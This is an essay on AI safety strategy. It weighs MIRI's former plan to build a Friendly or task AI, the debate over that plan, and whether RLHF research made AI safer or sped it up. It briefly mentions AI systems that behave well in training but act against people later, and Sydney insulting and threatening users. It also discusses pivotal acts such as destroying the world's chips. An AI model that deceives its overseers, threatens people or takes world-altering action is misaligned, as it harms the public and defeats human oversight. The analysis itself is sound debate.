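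Ganz, however, looked for it afterwards, in two organisations, one of which he had worked for. Knowing who won makes it easy to describe the winner's arguments as deliberation and the loser's as infighting. The union's success also has other plausible explanations. The government had just ended the *bracero* programme, which had supplied growers with Mexican contract labour, and the civil rights movement had made the public more sympathetic. In *Insurgency of the Powerless* (1977), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow compared the union with a failed farmworkers' campaign of the late 1940s and credited the later success mainly to outside allies and a less hostile government. Ganz's comparison controls better for such outside conditions, because his two groups operated at the same time and in the same valleys. But members of the supposedly weaker organisation began the strike.

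Ganz links the union's later decline to Chavez narrowing the leadership and driving out people who disagreed with him in the late 1970s. That fits Ganz's theory, but it is an imperfect test because growers and politicians had also turned against the union by then.

Inferring good strategy from success is risky even when nobody is biased. Suppose 30 out of 100 movements have good strategists and succeed 30% of the time, while the other 70 have poor strategists and succeed 20% of the time. There will be 23 successes, 14 of them by movements with poor strategists. Good strategy raises the chance of success by half in this example, yet anyone who studied only the successful movements would mostly be studying poor strategists who were lucky.

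*The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by William Gamson, covers groups that failed as well as groups that succeeded. Gamson sampled 53 of the many groups that challenged authority in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. Twenty groups achieved both, 22 achieved neither and 11 achieved only one.

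Among the 53 groups Gamson studied, those that tried to replace their opponents seldom won. Groups did better if they had a formal structure and central control and avoided splits, and some that used force did well. These results are in some tension with Ganz's theory, which favours open argument among varied leaders, because such argument can lead to splits. The two are compatible if leaders argue before a decision and act together after it, but 53 groups are too few to test that.

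Cause and effect may also be reversed in Gamson's results. Winning makes it easier for a group to stay united, and a group may turn to force because it is already strong. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980). Once he separated out the groups that wanted to displace their opponents, organisation and tactics no longer made a clear difference, and the timing of success followed national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson disputed this. If Goldstone was right, the choice of goal still mattered a great deal, and that choice is the most strategic one under the definitions used here.

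### What carries over to existential risk

It would be a mistake to apply numbers from these studies, such as 22% of profits or 1.5 points of growth, to alignment organisations. Calculating them depended on conditions that are mostly absent from work on existential risk.

| Condition | How the studies met it | Existential-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions | Mills weave every day, and firms report profits every year | A few large choices, many of which nobody can repeat |
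| Measurable output | Growth, profits, defects, union recognition | Early signs only; nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe |
| Comparison groups | Plants without the full help, other years in the same country, protest groups that failed | Only one world |
| Changes unrelated to results | Sudden deaths, random assignment | Rare, because funders and boards choose whom to back |

These limits don't apply to some smaller questions. A training programme could admit borderline applicants by lottery and, five years later, compare the careers of those who got in with those who didn't. That would test one early step in its theory of change, though not the later ones.

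It is more useful to know where leaders matter than how large their effect is. Leaders make the most difference where they face few constraints, as in autocracies without political parties and in small firms. Many alignment organisations are small, young and still run by their founders, so the choices of a few people probably determine what these organisations work on. There is much less evidence that this work changes what AI companies do. In that respect, an alignment organisation may be closer to an American mayor, who has too little control over events to have a measurable effect on crime.

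The studies of leaders' deaths also show why a disappointing average effect is weak evidence that strategy doesn't matter. In both countries and companies, the average effect of losing a leader was close to zero, but individual effects were large, some positive and some negative. Similarly, a field whose organisations seem to have achieved little overall might contain several that helped a lot and several that did comparable harm. In that case, telling them apart would be worth more than growing the whole field.

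The Indian mills show that an organisation can survive without being well run. Their owners overlooked improvements worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, even though the industry was competitive and they could count the defects. An alignment organisation can't count its failures in this way, and it can last as long as its donors believe in its work. But the mills' consultants already knew what worked, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

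A good record is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If we can learn little about a president from average growth in office, we can't learn much about a funder or a research director from a few successful grants or papers. According to Berry and Fowler, even in American football four seasons are too few to tell the best coaches from the lucky ones.

Strategic capacity is attractive to assess because a funder can observe who takes part in an organisation's decisions, whether they argue and whom they answer to, without waiting for the outcome. The evidence for it is a comparison of two unions, so it deserves only some weight. Accountability is the hardest of the three features to transfer to alignment organisations. Farmworkers paid dues, knew within weeks whether their wages had risen, and could leave the union. The people an alignment organisation hopes to protect include nearly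 everyone alive and many who aren't born yet, and most of them have never heard of it. In practice it answers to its donors, which is roughly the position the AFL-CIO's organisers were in.

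## Was MIRI's plan to build a safe AI a mistake on what was known then?

For most of its first twenty years, MIRI prepared for the possibility that it, or a very similar group, would have to build the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. It never came close to building one, and gave up mainly because the technical problem turned out to be too hard. Nobody could have been sure of that at the start, so the failure alone doesn't show that the plan was a mistake given what was known then.

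Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that MIRI's plan was a mistake, because there were good enough reasons to reject it at the time even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer, had been objecting to the plan since 2004.

### What MIRI planned

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the mission to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that is benevolent and stays that way as it improves itself, and his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposed a design for one. At first the institute wanted to build the AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption and alignment had become the main problem, but the institute still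 meant to build the AI. He explained, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," in a video that appeared online in 2011.

He had in mind what people at MIRI later called a sovereign. This AI would act on its own judgement and shape the whole future, guided by an estimate of what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research, and softened its mission. Its new bylaws allowed it to build a superintelligence only "as necessary", and its director, Luke Muehlhauser, hoped this wouldn't be necessary. That October Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a funder who had published a critical review of MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records Yudkowsky saying that the project didn't have to be "in MIRI's basement", but that its members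 would need to have worked with extreme concern for safety from the beginning. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to another project just before it destroyed the world.

The goal then became more modest. By June 2015 Yudkowsky was writing about a "task" AI, which would carry out a limited job and leave the larger questions to people. The job would be a *pivotal act*, a single intervention big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Suggestions included destroying the world's advanced computer chips and copying human researchers into software to work on the full problem at high speed. Eli Tyre, a commenter on Dai's post, recalls a deliberate switch from the sovereign to the task AI around 2016. MIRI published a version of the new plan in November 2017.

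A year later MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research confidential by default, partly because it feared that the results would help others build more capable AI. In December 2020 Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, wrote that this research had "largely failed". MIRI has since turned to arguing publicly for an international halt.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembers the plan differently. In a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he recalls a broader strategy of making technical progress on alignment, building a public research field around it, and helping the people who would make the big decisions to think more clearly. He objected to Dai's original wording, that MIRI planned to build an AI "to take over the world", and Dai changed it to "world-altering". Habryka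 sees a huge difference between planning to take control yourself and advising whoever ends up with such a system on how to use it safely.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembers discussions there about which pivotal act an AI could perform, but says it was unclear how large a part MIRI expected to play. Habryka also admits he knows much less about the confidential years. After rereading the old debates, he accepted that some people had argued for building the AI.

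The written record supports Dai for the period up to about 2013. For later years, there is much less evidence that MIRI itself meant to build anything, and some of it is second-hand, such as Dai's memory of Taylor telling him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

### Untested philosophy and hidden problems

Dai warns against inventing your own metaethics, just as software engineers warn each other against inventing their own encryption, because the inventor is usually the last person to see the flaw. Metaethics asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. A sovereign AI would have acted on Yudkowsky's answers to these questions, which most professional philosophers didn't share. Dai had asked him how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

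One commenter wondered whether academic philosophy might be so dysfunctional that its majority opinion counts for little. That may be so, but the commenter also conceded that having good grounds to think everyone else is wrong doesn't make you right. Having the AI work out humanity's wishes for itself didn't help enough either, because somebody still had to decide what counts as thinking more clearly and whose wishes to include. This objection to the sovereign plan is strong and was available at the time.

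Dai's objection is weaker against the task AI. A reply to *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, another of his posts, points out that an AI built only to enforce a pause, or only to copy human minds, would need decision theory but not ethics or metaethics. Dai accepts that he would press the point less in that case, and would instead ask whether any suitable task exists. If an AI destroyed all the chips, for example, companies would start making new ones the next day.

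Dai's second argument concerns what he calls *illegible* safety problems, which are so obscure or hard to explain that the people deciding whether to switch on an AI are likely to miss them. Even a very good team can be very unlikely to find every problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a design has 20 serious flaws and a small team has a 90% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding all 20 is only about 12%. If outside reviewers independently catch 90% of whatever the team misses, the chance rises to about 82%.

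Dai infers from this that a small team could never be justifiably confident enough to launch its AI, so the plan was pointless if the team was cautious, because it would never launch, and reckless if it launched anyway.

Dai's best evidence comes from cryptography. Experts there have published proofs that a system is secure, and someone has found years later that a proof relied on a false assumption, even though the whole research community had been able to check it. Cryptography is also simpler and better understood than alignment. A commenter who had worked for years towards a task AI replied that this argument proves too much, because experts do manage to build systems that are probably quite secure. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design over years or decades. MIRI's plan ruled that out because it depended on speed and secrecy.

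The dilemma leaves out a third option, though, which is to work on the problem, build the AI only if a solution is found, and stop otherwise. Habryka thinks MIRI did roughly this. That is some evidence that MIRI wasn't reckless, but it is limited, because MIRI stopped for lack of a design that worked. Giving up a design that seemed to work but that nobody else had checked would have been harder, and MIRI never had to do that.

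Research that never leads to a launch could still be useful if someone else used it. Muehlhauser told Dai that a charity had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and that MIRI was probably valuable for other reasons. But Yudkowsky's remarks to Karnofsky suggest that he expected little from passing results to outsiders unless they had shared his concerns from the start. So on his view, much of the benefit depended on MIRI or a very similar group launching an AI.

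### Power and consent

If the plan had worked, a few people would at some point have held enough power to change or destroy the world. Most of the world would not have trusted them with it, so Dai argues that MIRI would have had to break ethical rules that nearly everyone accepts. He compares this with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which says that nobody should build such an AI without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

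The idea that you shouldn't impose a deadly risk on people without their agreement is much older than either the 2013 plan or the 2025 statement, so it seems fair to judge the plan by it. Switching to a task AI would have reduced the problem, since its makers would have needed overwhelming power only for a while, though they might not have given it up afterwards. When the commenter who had worked on task AI imagined "a sane and moral process to work out governance", Dai asked whether anyone had ever written one down, and nobody in the discussion produced one.

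The same commenter had signed the 2025 statement. He thinks nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to anyway, it might be right for a careful group to get there first. Dai replied that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. That bias is an especially serious problem here because every group that believes it is the careful one can make the same argument. Sam Altman used a version of it when he proposed what became OpenAI. Dai also couldn't find any public statement from MIRI, made while it was pursuing its plans, that no one should build AGI. Such a statement would have made it harder for rivals to treat MIRI's position as permission to build it themselves.

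### Did the plan start a race?

Dai's last charge is that the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it much harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI was separate from his decision to tell people loudly how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. MIRI could have done its mathematics without giving talks or introducing anyone to investors, and Yudkowsky could have given the talks without planning to build anything.

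Byrnes, who wasn't involved at the time, doubts that MIRI's plan to build a safe AI sped anyone up. He guesses that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, expected MIRI to fail and saw no need to beat it, since DeepMind was taking a very different technical approach. He thinks the publicity probably brought powerful AI closer, but it also helped to create the field of alignment. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to spend more on "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI".

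The evidence for the different links varies a great deal.

| Claim | What is documented | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky led Shane Legg to AGI | Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, met the idea at a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 | That Legg wouldn't soon have met it elsewhere |
| Yudkowsky helped DeepMind to get started | He introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who says the endorsement counted | That DeepMind would have struggled to find other money |
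| MIRI's circle helped to cause OpenAI | Elon Musk and Altman founded it amid concern about AGI risk, and Altman's email names Google as the rival | That the concern came from MIRI's circle, and that there would have been no OpenAI without it |
| MIRI's plan drew rivals into a race | No founder is on record as racing MIRI | That others copied its example |
| The plan held back calls for a pause | Dai's post gives no instances, and a commenter asked for some | That the plan used up attention and money |

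The dates also count against Dai's version. When Legg heard that talk, Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous, so the talk was neither a warning about the risk nor part of a plan to contain it. The introduction to Thiel came in 2010, three years before the plan that Dai mainly criticises, although the institute had been talking about building an AI since 2000.

If Yudkowsky's introduction contributed to the founding of OpenAI, it most plausibly did so through DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a year before Altman's email, and in 2017 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, called DeepMind the "enemy" in his journal. If there was a 30% chance that DeepMind would not have got going without the introduction, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, then there was a 15% chance that the introduction was necessary for OpenAI by this route. Those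 figures are guesses, but even a much lower chance would be a lot of influence for one introduction. This is evidence about the effects of networking and publicity, but hardly any about MIRI's plan to build its own AI.

### Compared with what?

Byrnes also made a more general objection, in a reply that he described as 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. As he understood it, MIRI's supporters had always thought the plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. To refute that view, a critic has to name a feasible alternative and show that it is better, not just list the plan's faults.

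He thinks any project to build a superintelligence would face the problems of untested philosophy, hidden flaws, dangerous concentrations of power and a lack of consent. He expects that a large international laboratory would face them all and would probably do worse than MIRI. He also argues that if MIRI waited for the world's agreement, somebody else would build the AI first. This argument depends on his belief that superintelligence requires mainly ideas and not much computing power. If it needs enormous numbers of chips, governments can count and control them, which makes delay more feasible.

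Dai proposed human intelligence augmentation as one alternative at the time. Society would use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of exceptional ability, hold back AI until they grew up, and let them solve alignment. The novelist Vernor Vinge had already described intelligence augmentation in 1993 as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, and Carl Shulman had written about repeated embryo selection in 2009.

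Byrnes thinks it would have made little difference. Most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety, and he believes those who work on AI have done more to advance dangerous systems than safe ones. More geniuses would speed up both kinds of work, so the world would reach the same outcome sooner. Parents could try to select for good judgement as well as intelligence, but the science for that doesn't exist, and he sees no reason why they would choose the traits that help with AI risk.

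Timing is an even bigger difficulty. A child born in 2015 after such a programme would turn 18 in 2033 and need several more years to become a researcher. So augmentation could only have worked together with a delay of decades, and if the world could manage that, most of the benefit would come from the delay.

Habryka now thinks augmentation looks like a much better bet than building the AI directly. Yudkowsky had rejected it only mildly and had said that other people might reasonably pursue it, but few did. One participant in the discussion had thought for years that others were better placed to work on it, and said that people he spoke to more recently assumed MIRI was already doing so. A well-regarded organisation can discourage work on an option because others believe it is already working on it.

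Some people inside MIRI also defended delay. In 2015 Soares told Dai that he could see only two ways to a good outcome, an aligned AI or a very large amount of global coordination. He thought both would be hard and that aligned AI was slightly more promising, though he strongly supported attempts at coordination. Favouring aligned AI was defensible in 2015, when hardly any politician had heard of the problem. But the AI industry was also far smaller then and had much less money to resist coordination.

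Byrnes is right that a bad plan may be the best one available, but he compares plans for the whole world. MIRI was a small charity deciding how to spend its own time, and it had more modest options than stopping AI everywhere. Dai suggested three in 2013: training safety experts, pushing for regulation, and funding more public research on strategy. None depended on a global pause or on anyone trusting MIRI with a superintelligence. They might have achieved little, but they were feasible alternatives of the kind Byrnes asks for.

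### Would the plan have failed harmlessly?

Richard Ngo defends MIRI's plan on different grounds. Its first step was to solve *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of what it means for any agent to have goals, form beliefs and make decisions. Other groups put money and computing power into systems they didn't understand, but MIRI would have had nothing to build until it had the theory, so failing to find it would have hurt nobody. Ngo expects that if MIRI had succeeded, it would have understood its situation much better and could have revised the rest of the plan. He compares this with expected utility theory, which changed how many people think about decisions.

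Dai is more worried about what would have happened if MIRI had nearly succeeded. He thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short, because otherwise MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. In an earlier exchange he noted that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, had both looked very good until people found they were incomplete. MIRI might likewise have found the flaw in its own theory only after launching the AI.

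Suppose there was a 90% chance that MIRI would find no theory, a 9% chance that it would find one with a hidden flaw, and a 1% chance that it would find a correct one. The plan would fail harmlessly nine times out of ten. But if MIRI had something to launch, the odds would be nine to one that it was flawed. Ngo's defence applies to the most likely outcome, in which MIRI finds no theory, while Dai's objection is about the cases in which the plan would have mattered.

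A near miss could even be worse than no attempt. Muehlhauser asked Dai in 2013 whether he would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai wasn't sure. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them, but one built around a slightly wrong account of human values might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Muehlhauser agreed that this was a real danger and hoped the research would show how large it was.

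The research stage also carried risks. Dai feared that interesting mathematical papers would attract people who cared nothing about safety, and asked how MIRI would get them all to stop if it changed its mind. Soares partly agreed, saying a good theory of reasoning under uncertainty would probably bring powerful AI closer, but he would rather have 10 years and solid foundations than 20 years that produced "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He expected the default path to end badly anyway, so he thought MIRI's work would mostly make some losses happen sooner, and might create a few wins.

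Companies went on to build modern AI by training large neural networks, which had little to do with MIRI's mathematics. The confidentiality policy further reduced the risk of leaks, but it also excluded reviewers who might have found hidden flaws. This tradeoff was reasonable while MIRI was only doing research, but it would have been terrible if MIRI had come close to launching an AI.

On the evidence of 2013, MIRI's research was a defensible bet, but its intention to launch an AI was not. The dangers of a small, secretive team were clear enough without further technical results, and MIRI could have published the conditions under which it would refuse to go ahead. It is harder to judge how badly its leaders reasoned, because they wrote down so little of their reasoning. Muehlhauser admitted in 2013 that MIRI's strategy meetings kept returning to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known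 for at least five years and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written up.

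## Did the choice of research agendas make AI safer or speed it up?

While MIRI worked on theory, much of the rest of the field turned to training language models to behave better. The best-known result is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF made models more helpful and better behaved. It also helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted, which brought more money into AI. People in the field still disagree about whether the safety gains were worth the faster AI development.

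### Which worlds an agenda is for

An organisation that picks a research agenda is betting on what the alignment problem is like. Practical training methods are most useful if the problem is moderately hard and today's models resemble future dangerous ones, while mathematical theory matters most if practical methods will stop working once AI is much cleverer than people.

The field as a whole can hedge by dividing its effort between research agendas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment is either moderately hard or very hard. If everyone worked on practical methods, the chance of a good outcome would rise by 8 percentage points if alignment is moderately hard and not at all if it is very hard. If everyone worked on theory, the chance would rise by 6 points if alignment is very hard and not at all if it is moderately hard. Assume diminishing returns, so that a quarter of the effort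 produces half the gain. Suppose also that practical work speeds up AI, which would lower the chance of a good outcome by 2 points if alignment is very hard and everyone did practical work, and by proportionately less if fewer people did.

| Belief that alignment is only moderately hard | Best share for practical work, ignoring the speed-up | Best share, counting the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 96% |
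| 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 0% |

In the middle row, practical work has an expected value of 4 points (half of 8) and theory has 3 (half of 6). With these diminishing returns, the best split is proportional to the squares of those values, 16 to 9, which gives practical work 64%. The speed-up lowers practical work's expected value by 1 point to 3, the same as theory's, so the best split becomes equal.

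In this example, the speed-up hardly matters to the optimist, but it leaves the pessimist with no case for practical work. In the second post of *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo says it is fine to focus on worlds where alignment is relatively easy, as he thinks Jan Leike often does. He objects when that work makes things worse in the harder worlds.

An organisation also has to consider what everyone else is doing. If nine tenths of the field does practical work and half would be best, the next team should probably do theory. But researchers often copy a respected group. A commenter on Ngo's post thinks this happened with AI control, which Redwood Research chose for reasons specific to its position. He says many junior researchers took up control without understanding those reasons and partly wasted their time.

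### From safety proposal to chatbot

Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, explains why he worked on it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judged good. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge actions they don't understand and a model could behave well in training but act against them later.

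By about 2018 there were three similar proposals for supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. Christiano's iterated amplification would combine many copies of a model to help a person judge harder questions. In debate, proposed by his colleague Geoffrey Irving, two AIs would argue in front of a human judge. Leike's recursive reward modelling would use AI assistants to help people evaluate the next AI. All three needed a way for a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Many machine-learning researchers doubted that this was practical, and RLHF was meant to show that it was.

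To train a model this way, developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The usual formula is:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and a 2-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method rewards what people approve of, which isn't always what is true or good for them.

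OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach simple behaviours in toy environments. Christiano planned a language-model version for early 2018, but the team finished it only in 2019. A follow-up paper on summarising text brought the method close to ready for products. It also measured how results get worse when training pushes too hard for a high score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of such work, praised the researchers for expecting this failure and measuring it. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

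Meanwhile Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was pushing to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed models that could discuss human values. Irving supported this, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed it internally. This push led to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. In early 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions.

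Another OpenAI team built WebGPT, which could look things up online. Its leader, John Schulman, argued that this would make models more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A colleague says in a comment that he told them at the time this was a poor reason. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and according to Ngo, someone on the team described it as "WebGPT minus the Web".

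DeepMind followed a similar path after Irving moved there. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, its first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo finds this absurd, because the company was building a new kind of product to have something to align. Anthropic then trained an assistant with RLHF, and later replaced some of the human ratings with AI ratings.

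### How well the chain holds up

Christiano confirms the early part of this history, including that some of his team moved on to applying RLHF in products. OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT in its announcement. The link to WebGPT is less certain, since it rests mainly on what people told Ngo.

Ngo's strongest evidence for RLHF's commercial value needs a correction. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to answers from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo uses this against Christiano's claim that supervised learning, in which a model imitates good examples, would have had much the same effect. He adds in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised training, but the InstructGPT paper makes this comparison with GPT-3 without that training. The chart Ngo cites does include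 a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, but as the baseline against which the researchers scored the other models.

So the famous comparison is between a model trained on both examples and human feedback and a model trained on neither, and it can't show how much the feedback added. Other results in the paper are more useful. People liked ordinary GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then a model trained on examples, and they liked the RLHF models most. RLHF did beat imitation, but good prompting and imitation had already achieved part of the improvement over ordinary GPT-3.

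Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that InstructGPT may have learned to please the particular people who rated it. Ngo accepted that allowing for this could shrink the hundredfold figure a lot. However, the InstructGPT paper found similar preferences among raters who had supplied no training data.

### How much time did RLHF cost?

Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that it usefully improved safety while doing little to speed up AI. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argues that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He also thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and far better than the public expected a language model to be.

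Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this estimate unreasonable, but Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. He therefore meant an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

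They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly into building AGI and counted each dollar three to five times as heavily. Both figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, but Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his estimate RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

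He was more worried about ChatGPT bringing Google and Microsoft into a direct race, an effect that a count of weeks doesn't measure. He thought the two companies were less careful than the existing AGI labs and harder to regulate.

Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is uncertain evidence about whether a company could manage without RLHF. Sydney insulted and threatened users, and outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that supervised learning couldn't produce a viable product. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It is also hard to compare RLHF with supervised learning because some supervised models learned from answers that people had rated highly, which some researchers count as a form of RLHF.

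Habryka and Christiano disagreed about whether someone else would have done the RLHF work. Habryka noted that no capabilities lab outside Christiano's circle had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman would have done the same work, or something equally good. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety too.

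RLHF probably mattered more to the product than Christiano thought, since avoiding a few terrible answers can matter more to a company than improving the average one. But even Habryka's estimate of the speed-up is a few months, and much of that reflects OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Christiano thinks the stronger criticism of safety-minded researchers is that they helped to train large language models at all.

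### Does early progress prevent later jumps?

Christiano also argued that some acceleration could be good for safety. If researchers hold back an easy improvement while computing power keeps growing, unused potential builds up, which people in the field call an *overhang*. When someone makes the improvement, AI may advance suddenly, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when such systems exist and researchers can observe the real problems.

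Suppose, using invented numbers, that early progress leads to dangerous AI in ten years, with nearly dangerous systems available for the last three. Holding back delays dangerous AI to 13 years, but nearly dangerous systems are available only for the last year. If a year of safety research is worth the same whenever it happens, holding back is better because it gives researchers 13 years instead of ten. If a year with nearly dangerous systems is worth five ordinary years, early progress is better because it gives them the equivalent of 22 ordinary years (7 + 15) instead of 17 (12 + 5). The two options are equal when a year with nearly dangerous systems is worth two and a half ordinary years.

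In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people used the overhang argument to justify speeding up whatever they were already working on, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. Different people used it to defend better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, which left the supply of computer chips as almost the only remaining limit. Sam Altman also made the argument, and then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

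Chips may not be a reliable limit either. Early progress attracts investment, some of which pays for more computing power. Several people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. Ngo thinks this defeats the argument, because the chip supply wouldn't slow such a process. A commenter replied that the process would run more slowly on fewer chips, so reaching rapid self-improvement earlier could still help. Another thought the timing had turned out badly, because rapid self-improvement now seems most likely to happen when spending on hardware is growing fastest.

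Sam Marks, who defends much of the RLHF work, calls the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. The basic idea is sound, but using it to justify a project requires a forecast of what will limit AI years later, and the forecasters predicted investment badly, so the idea is a weak reason to do something otherwise harmful.

### Was there a better route?

Christiano worked on RLHF mainly because he thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could study harder problems. The safety benefits came more slowly than he had hoped. He expected techniques such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. The objection he finds most compelling is that the field could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, since most of the follow-up work didn't succeed at the scale of GPT-3. Ngo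 says that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" after RLHF never came.

Marks thinks Ngo too readily assumes there was no benefit. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they write out reasoning that people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that can't be graded automatically, including safety research. Marks thinks building AI from language models contributed to all of this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. The good behaviour of current models can't settle this disagreement on its own.

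The earlier reply that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment also applies to research agendas. Perhaps no agenda would have given a better balance between the two. Marks adds that alignment work will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of a product's most visible faults are alignment problems.

Whether the field did badly also depends on what we compare it with. One commenter on Ngo's post believes that if everyone worried about safety had refused to do capabilities work, alignment would be further ahead at today's level of capability, because many more people would have worked on it. Another thinks alignment is further ahead than it would have been if the field had never existed. Both could easily be true. The claim that no better route existed seems reasonable for RLHF but much less so for scaling up GPT-3, because safety researchers could have left that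 to others and worked on something else.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute. A company could train one copy of a base model on good conversations and another with RLHF, then compare how many users each copy keeps and how each behaves when people try to provoke it. Companies' internal plans from 2020 to 2022 would show whether teams with no link to the safety community were about to build the same thing. The best test of the benefits is whether oversight methods that grew out of RLHF still catch bad behaviour in models more capable than their supervisors.

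### The bet on theory

Agent foundations, the theory that MIRI set out to develop, is a very different research agenda. Ngo now works on it and thinks it is going well. He sees it mainly as a way to understand and align the neural networks that companies are building anyway, though he used to see it, as MIRI once did, mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch.

One of its best-known results concerns programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. If two identical programs follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate", both cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever. The programs can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The logician Martin Löb proved that any system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the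 statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists, and both find it.

This is a real discovery about how agents could trust each other without a shared history or an enforcer. But nobody can prove such things about a modern language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A former contributor, whose work supplied the main result of a paper on this kind of cooperation, says agent foundations has little connection to the AIs companies are developing now. He calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves others to decide whether it deserves funding.

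An AI researcher who replied to Ngo doubts that intelligence has simple laws like those of physics, and expects any neat theory of it to rest on unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answers that motion, evolution and computation also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, Darwin and Turing. That is fair, but people remember those successes because they were rare. Still, agent foundations has had far fewer researchers than neural networks, so its modest results so far are only weak evidence that it will fail.

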